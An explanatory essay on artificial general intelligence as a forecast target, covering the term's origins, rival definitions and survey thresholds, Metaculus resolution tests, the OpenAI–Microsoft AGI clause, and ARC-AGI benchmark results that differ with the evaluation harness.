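# Artificial general intelligence as a technology prediction: definitions, disputed timing, and social and ecological assessment

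## What does it mean to predict artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, from drafting a contract to learning an unfamiliar job. Some executives say that it has already arrived, and other people doubt that it is close. Researchers, survey teams and forecasting websites meanwhile publish dates for it, and the dates have moved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had shifted within five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. (Language models drafted most of that review, and its human authors checked and revised the text.)

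Predicted dates for AGI are easy to misread because AGI has no agreed threshold. A crewed landing on Mars, by contrast, is a single event, and people agree on what counts as one. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2035" may expect different things, and people who expect the same thing may give different years.

### General and narrow

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026). Early researchers wanted machines that think broadly, as people do. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts that they made little headway, and that the field did much better with programs for one kind of problem at a time. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* calls such programs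 "narrow AI" and gives examples including chess playing, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem proving.

A narrow program can far outdo any person at its own task, but it cannot transfer that ability to other tasks. The best chess program cannot fill in a tax return, and more chess training will not help it do so.

Generality and skill are therefore separate scales. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) as general but barely articulate. Superintelligence lies far along the scale of skill. It means a hypothetical machine that far surpasses people in virtually all intellectual activities, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. A predicted date for AGI is therefore not a predicted date for superintelligence.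 Musser quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. An order that President Trump issued in September 2026, which tells US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", is unlikely to reduce this confusion.

Large language models have also blurred the line between narrow and general. Developers train them mainly on one task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. On that basis, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, holds that a truly intelligent system would not have to read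 the whole internet first. Bach is judging systems by how efficiently they learn, whereas Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of tasks they can attempt.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom. He asked what would happen to the balance of power if states could completely automate military production. He argued that people had always limited the pace of an arms race because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. In his view, a machine that could replace the human brain would remove that limit, and no state could then risk starting late.

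Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He thought they might appear in the first few decades of the 21st century, partly based on extrapolations of computer power. The phrase therefore originated in a forecast, which was mostly about arms races and the risk of war between states.

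Few people noticed. The term spread from a second, independent start. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, relates that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Ben Goertzel knew that this would annoy people, since a chess program is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005, IBM to 2007.)

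Another candidate, "strong AI", was already in use. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and because philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" usefully echoed the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded that the word was imperfect, because any real system will handle some problems better than others, so generality is a matter of degree.

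For some years AGI was the declared goal of a small group. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many AI researchers shared this goal but hid it to protect their reputations. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference series began in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel believes these meetings made the subject more respectable, though he admits nobody can say how the field would have developed without them.

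Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, another founder, told an audience in San Francisco in August 2010 that he would talk about approaches to building AGI, and hesitated before saying the term, according to a profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made AGI its stated goal and defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, according to TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026).

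This history matters when deciding how far to trust a forecast. The people who see the newest systems first now often work for firms that raise money on the prospect of AGI, so they know more than outsiders but also gain more from predicting that it will arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

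Most current forecasts rest on the progress of *trained models*. These are very large mathematical functions, the biggest of which have billions or more adjustable numbers. If the training text contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the training software gives the model the first five words, compares its prediction with the actual sixth, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. When the developers stop this process and keep the numbers fixed, they have a trained model. Because they don't program its abilities line by line, they discover much of what it can do by testing it.

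All this takes arithmetic, and people in the field call the computing resources that perform it *compute*. They often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute appeals to forecasters because it depends on things they can track, such as chip prices and company investment. Sarma and colleagues list compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value. But compute is only an input, and two models trained with the same amount can differ in ability.

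Researchers measure the ability of AI systems with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which they compare systems with one another or with people. A benchmark might consist of several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A high score is good evidence that a system can solve problems of that kind, but it may not be evidence of the broader ability that AGI requires.

To predict when AGI will arrive, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. This spread is called a *probability distribution*. Suppose a forecaster, Anna, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, leaving 20% for later or never. Her *median* is 2040, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median is more convenient than an average because Anna cannot average "never" with the years.

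A median also doesn't show how the probability is spread over the years. A second forecaster, Ben, might share Anna's median of 2040 but give a 35% chance by 2030. Newspapers would report that the two agree, but Ben's estimate of the near-term risk is three and a half times Anna's, which matters to a government that has to decide whether to prepare this year.

Surveys combine the forecasts of many people. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. This means the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that such machines would arrive by 2047 rather than later or never, but it does not show that the researchers agreed.

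Finally, a forecast needs *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for deciding whether it came true. These specify which test a system must pass, who judges it and by what deadline. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Two people who had bet on "AGI by 2030" with no further terms would have had no agreed way to settle the bet.

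Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where members of the public submit probabilities, define artificial general intelligence by a list of concrete tests. This narrows the question, and the tests are usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the predicted dates on such sites earlier than those from surveys with wider definitions.

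### Invention, use and effect

Even a well-defined capability leaves open which moment the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages.

- **Capability existence** is the first time that any system has the ability in question, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know. The company itself may be unsure, because controlled tests can establish performance on narrow tasks much more easily than broad competence in the world.
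- **Operational deployment** comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working, before broad social effects appear.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, and the two can be decades apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may move faster because companies can distribute software through the internet almost at once, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that figure measures deployment, whereas the electricity figure concerns productivity. We cannot infer from the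 fast uptake of a chatbot how soon economic statistics will change.

Sarma and colleagues illustrate the point with a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both predictions could be correct, even though they appear to conflict. Suppose that in 2029 a laboratory builds a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people do. The laboratory keeps the system in-house at first, for legal and security reasons, and later sells access. Through the 2030s firms run trials, reorganise departments and argue with their insurers about who pays for mistakes. Employment figures do not show a large change that economists can attribute to AI until 2046.

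The two predictions in the story are compatible only because at least fifteen years pass between the invention and its large effects on work. Electrification took longer than that, but someone who expects capable AI to speed up its own adoption would find the gap implausibly long and have to reject one of the predictions. The predictions also conflict if the researcher meant AI that transforms the economy, as some definitions require. Separating the stages resolves disputes in which people mean different things, and reveals a real disagreement about how quickly institutions change. Sarma and colleagues accept that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information.

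The stages also matter for decisions. A system that helps its user break into computers can do harm before many people have it, so safety rules have to respond to the first stage. Policies on jobs and education can respond to observed changes in the labour market. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

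The scheme traces effects from the laboratory outwards, but society also influences the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, but note that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could interrupt them. Most of these concern money, supply or politics, so even a forecast of the first stage depends on assumptions about society. An account of AGI as a prediction therefore has to cover what people are predicting, when they expect it, and what else its arrival depends on and affects.

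## Which definitions of AGI do forecasts use?

Most forecasters define AGI by the work a system can do, and some by its effects on society, which lets them avoid defining intelligence. Other researchers score AI systems on tests of reasoning, memory and similar abilities. Definitions that sound alike can require such different machines that switching between them moves a forecast by decades.

### Most jobs or every task

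OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes systems that need a person to steer them through every task. The word "outperform" also excludes systems that only match humans, although Sarma and colleagues paraphrase the standard as performance "at or above human level".

"Most" is the hardest word to apply, because OpenAI does not say whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Suppose office workers hold 40% of the jobs in some country and earn 55% of the wages. An AI system that outperformed all of them would cover most of the country's work measured by wages, but less than half measured by jobs. OpenAI also does not specify in the Charter whether the system has to beat average workers or the best in each field.

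Surveys of experts use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) applies it to a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The machine only has to match people, and the cost of running it is irrelevant. Sarma and colleagues sensibly take this to mean matching a typical member of each profession. Read literally, the definition would set almost no standard for surgery, because a typical human cannot perform it.

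The research group AI Impacts also uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but for something much harder. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and told them that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task instead of "most professions", and machines must outperform humans at lower cost, where equal quality was enough before. The survey asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member. It also asked them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before anyone adopted it.

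The two versions of HLMI are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's definition correctly in their chapter on definitions, but in the next chapter they attach it to a result from the AI Impacts survey, which used a much stricter definition.

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about *full automation of labour* (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The survey wording repeats the instruction to think of feasibility and requires only that such machines "could be built". This contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

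In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two definitions are nearly equivalent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers should be able to do every occupation too. If HLMI implies FAOL, then FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

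Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that many respondents did not apply the written definitions very strictly, which is a reason for caution about any single date from such a survey.

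### Higher standards and narrower jobs

Some forecasters compare AI with strong performers instead of typical workers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, defined AGI in its 2026 survey as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also asked how likely it is that most of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panel agreement is a practical test, though members could change their standards before then.

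The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the speed of AI progress, uses a more demanding definition, *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which means a system that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to unfamiliar situations. Sarma and colleagues describe this as the ability to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", so the system may be expensive. The project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the *automated coder*, which can take over all the programming at a company developing AGI.

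An automated coder would be much narrower than AGI, but forecasters care about it because programming is a large part of AI research, and a company that automated it might reach the later milestones sooner. Other definitions cover automating all of AI research and development, or science in general. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic adviser and writer on AI, proposed a threshold based on automating scientific and technological advancement. The Nobel Turing Challenge of 2016 called for discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, a standard that almost no living scientist would meet.

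No particular human comparator is a natural choice. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". A steadily improving machine would pass the median accountant, the 90th-percentile accountant and the best accountant in turn, without necessarily changing abruptly at any of these points. But the choice matters economically, because an employer with an average accountant might be interested in a machine that passes the median, while a firm that sells exceptional expertise might have to wait for one that passes the best.

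### AI defined by its effects

Karnofsky defined *transformative AI* in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition that doesn't compare AI with humans. Forecasters who need something measurable often measure this as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. The growth version is extreme, since an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while at 30% a year it doubles in under three.

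A definition of this sort depends on the size of the change, whatever type of machine causes it. A collection of narrow systems could be transformative without any of them being general, and a fully general machine might have only modest effects if it were too expensive to run or if governments restricted its use. The definition is therefore useful to someone planning for upheaval, but slow to apply, because economists would have to wait for the growth figures and then establish that AI had caused them.

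### The tests on Metaculus

Nobody ever has to rule that a survey answer has come true. A forecasting website does have to close its questions eventually, and Metaculus has written the most concrete definitions of AGI in wide use. It has two. The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and forecasters now know it as the question about "weakly general AI". One system has to meet four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet, according to Metaculus:

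- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. The test has to be of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
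- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on another forecasting site, mirrors its terms. These conditions need only be within the reach of some humans:

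- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every field.
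- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

In both cases the system has to be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees during a game. This requirement is meant to stop a developer from bundling a chess program, a chatbot and a robot controller and calling the result general.

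Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. For the easier question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute by majority vote. For the harder one, such a committee can also resolve the question on its own. Remarks that AGI has arrived, such as those from the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI in September 2026, would not suffice, because neither man claimed that a system had passed these tests.

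Several of the conditions have become less useful. The short Turing test no longer reliably distinguishes models from people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people conversed for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. The Loebner standard is also hard to apply, and Metaculus' administrators have had to work out what it requires from transcripts of old contests. The two-hour Turing test remains more useful, because success over five minutes is little evidence that a model could pass two hours of hostile questioning.

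Ethan Mollick, who studies AI use at the Wharton business school, judged in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four "weakly general" conditions, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. His tally combines three different models, but Metaculus requires a single system to meet every condition. A newer model could presumably do all three. It is harder to show that the model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, as the SAT condition requires, because developers train large models on huge amounts of web text, which include practice papers and worked answers. That limit made sense for a system that researchers trained on a small, known set of exams.

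The Atari condition could keep the question open for years, even if a capable system existed, because nobody had made a proper attempt. A company that sells office software has little commercial reason to spend time on a game from the 1980s. However, the condition does test how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, which is closer to the original idea of general intelligence than an exam score is.

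The question set and the programming benchmark in the harder question are subject to two common problems with published tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum, and that test questions leak into training data. Researchers may then stop reporting results on the old test. A Metaculus question opened in 2022 about the best scores on the easier part of APPS was due to resolve at the end of December 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

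The model car is the most disputed condition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. A system could do remote jobs well and still fail to assemble the car. Sarma and colleagues argue the opposite, that the tests are easier than AGI in the broad sense. Both are right, because the four tests cover a tiny part of what people do at work, but one of them requires a physical skill that many definitions leave out. Even the robotics test is narrow, since a single successful assembly would satisfy it.

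### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main corporate partner, had a contractual reason to define AGI. Their early agreements licensed to Microsoft only the technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had reached AGI. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

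A profit threshold is a poor measure of generality. An excellent program that only designs drugs could pass it, while a system able to do every job would fail if its developer had to give it away or faced ten competitors with equally good systems. The threshold is still attractive for a contract, because accountants can measure profit and nobody can yet measure general intelligence in a way both sides accept.

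The two companies' interests also conflicted, because a declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep technology and revenue that it otherwise had to share with Microsoft. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the successive versions of the clause, quotes another term that let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

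The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute limits, which Microsoft described as far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Compute is much easier to check than AGI, but Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds crude because compute is only a rough guide to ability and a developer can design a model to stay just below the threshold.

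The arrangement lasted half a year. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but on 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, quotes the statement that these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and concludes that the AGI condition is gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The companies chose to base the contract on calendar dates even though they already had a written definition of AGI and an agreed judge.

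### One system under every definition

The table compares the main definitions. HLMI appears twice because the two versions share little except the name.

| Definition | Tasks covered | Human comparator | Cost condition | Physical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | None | Unclear | Nobody named |
| HLMI, 2016 wording | Most professions | A typical human | None | Depends which professions make up "most" | Nobody named |
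| HLMI, AI Impacts wording | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Nobody named |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | None | Excluded | Nobody named |
| Transformative AI | Any, if the effects are large enough | None | None | Not required | Nobody named |
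| Weakly general AI | Four tests | College-educated adults and SAT students | None | None | A demonstration or developers' statement; a vote of three if disputed |
| First general AI system | Four tests | People in conversation, otherwise fixed scores | None | Assembling a model car | A demonstration, developers' statement or vote of three |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause | Reportedly any that earn enough | None reported | Reported profit threshold | None reported | OpenAI's board, then an expert panel |

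A hypothetical AI system illustrates how much the differences between definitions matter. It can do all remote office work as well as a typical employee in each job, but it cannot control a robot, and for some jobs it costs more than the person it would replace.

The system is not HLMI in the AI Impacts sense because it cannot lay bricks, only matches people at office work, and sometimes costs more than they do. It falls short of FAOL for the same reasons. It also misses TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold because it is only as good as a typical tax lawyer, not one at the 90th percentile. Cost and robotics play no part in those two failures. It does not qualify as Metaculus's "first general AI system" because it cannot build the model car.

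The system might meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires only typical performance and ignores cost. That depends on whether office professions make up most professions, and so on how finely professions are divided. A list that separates tax lawyers from patent lawyers but groups all builders together would make the system more likely to qualify. The Charter has the same problem with "most", and it also requires a system to outperform humans, which one that equals a typical employee does not clearly do. A company eager to announce AGI could argue that the system outperforms half of them.

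We would need more information to judge the system by other definitions. Its office work does not show whether it can learn an Atari game in 100 hours. It can program as well as a typical programmer, but an AI company's own programmers are probably better, so it may not be an automated coder. Whether it is transformative depends on how many firms use it and what they do with the time saved. It might also earn large profits from jobs it does cheaply, even while other employers find it too expensive.

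Under the cost condition, a system with capable robotic hands could outperform people at every task and still not meet the AI Impacts definition, because it must also cost less than human workers. The survey wording does not specify whose wages to use in the comparison, and the machine might cost less than a clerk in Zurich but more than one in Dhaka. A fall in electricity prices could therefore bring about HLMI without any change in what the machine can do.

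### Does the disagreement show that AGI is incoherent?

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that disagreement over a definition naturally grows as the target gets near. A sceptic could instead take the disagreement over AGI as evidence that the concept is incoherent and that its arrival can't be meaningfully predicted.

The choice of definition matters more when AGI is close. Similarly, a traveller in New York can estimate when they will reach London without specifying where in London, but once they are on the city's orbital motorway they have to say whether they mean the first suburb, the office or the hotel, because the arrival times differ by an hour or more and an hour now matters. When AGI seemed fifty years away, a five-year gap between two definitions was small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. If AGI is close, the same gap may determine whether it counts as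 already here.

This explains why the arguments have become louder, and it is a good reply to anyone who treats the existence of a dispute as proof of confusion. But the analogy assumes that all the definitions lie close together along one road, and only some do. A typical professional, a 90th-percentile professional and the best professional are successive points on the same scale. Physical skill, price and economic effect are separate matters, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others. If robots remained clumsy for another forty years, the dates for meeting office-based and all-tasks definitions would stay forty years apart, however good the software became.

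Nearness did not create the gap of more than sixty years between survey forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, which already existed in 2016, when researchers thought both were decades away. Because the two definitions describe almost the same machines, the gap is better evidence that people respond to wording than that the underlying idea makes no sense.

Interests also affect how people define AGI. Musser recounts that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines outside it, while the leading laboratories have lately been trying to remove it. A laboratory that wants to announce success, or a company that loses its licence when the announcement is made, has more reason to argue over the definition when the announcement looks close.

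The term "AGI" seems vague rather than incoherent. A pocket calculator is not AGI by any serious definition, while a machine that did every job better and more cheaply than people would satisfy nearly all the work-based ones. Reasonable people disagree about a broad range of systems between these two, including today's most capable ones. Vague terms can still be useful. Legislators handle the vagueness of "adult" by choosing an age, and a forecaster can likewise choose and state a threshold for AGI, but the resulting date then applies only to that threshold. A forecast for HLMI in the AI Impacts sense could be accurate even if Metaculus' "weakly general AI" had arrived decades earlier.

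## Can AGI be measured, and has it arrived?

A threshold for AGI is of little use until someone can check whether a system has passed it. Definitions based on work are hard to check, because a thorough test would mean trying a system at most of the jobs people do. Some researchers have therefore defined AGI by the abilities that let one person learn so many different jobs. Their definitions gained practical importance in September 2026, when senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived.

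### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, set out one such definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had mostly measured skill, and Chollet objected that developers can raise a program's skill at a task by writing knowledge of the task into it, or by training it on more examples than a person could see in a lifetime. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the program would handle a task its developers had not prepared it for.

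Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for what the system already knew, how much it practiced, and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after five thousand, they would score equally on a test of skill. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided she had not played a similar game before. Such prior experience is hard to rule out for a large language model, because its training text covers so much that few tasks are certain to be new to it.

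Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, just as efficiently. The tests require only "core knowledge", meaning basic notions such as objects and counting, so that having read more gives little advantage.

The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and applies it to a new grid. Progress on these puzzles was slow for years and then very fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 public contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. Commercial models have scored higher still, and ARC Prize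 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Prize 2025* also warns about such gains. It judges that the leading models still reason well only where their training has covered the relevant knowledge, and that this allows new forms of contamination. A model can become familiar with this type of puzzle without having seen the particular ones in the test.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, build up a picture of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. For each level it took the median number of actions among the people who completed that level as the human baseline. (People who gave up do not count, so the baseline is somewhat better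 than the performance of a typical tester.)

At the launch, every leading system scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. The two models scored almost the same on the grid puzzles. Skill at working out a rule from given examples evidently did not predict performance well in a game where the player has to find the examples.

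### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs differed only in the *harness*, the software that gives a model tasks, tools and memory during a test.

A language model has no record of its previous move unless software supplies it again. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model has written for later use and discards the rest of its reasoning. A person playing under these conditions would forget everything after each move except what they had written in a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

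ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much working the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
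| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the reasoning-effort setting hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The model could work out the games either way, but it often lost track of what it had worked out. The scores are noisy, as the odd dip at the low setting shows. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore describes a model together with its memory software, and a headline that names only the model omits a factor that can change the score by tens of points.

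Neither score is definitive. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet nevertheless accepts companies' own settings if they are general and available to any customer, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The adapter's features qualify because they are documented and open to any developer.

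For judging whether a machine can learn a new game as well as a person can, 99.9% seems the fairer figure, because the human players kept their memories. For measuring progress between models, it is misleading unless both models had the same help. Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already obtained 38.3% with GPT-5.6 by preserving its reasoning in a similar way, although reportedly on the public games rather than the private ones.

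With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI systems able to finish the games would still need more actions than people.

That result meets Chollet's standard of learning as efficiently as a human if we count actions, but not if we count money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the test has games. ARC Prize also puts the cost of the electricity a human brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Counting actions from the start of the game also leaves out everything the model absorbed in training, which Chollet's definition would count as experience. Even this test therefore measures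 his standard only partly.

Other companies have since caught up. In November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Its leaderboard mixes the two harnesses, so these scores should be compared with caution. On the standard harness alone, Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reverses their order. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

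### Grades instead of a finishing line

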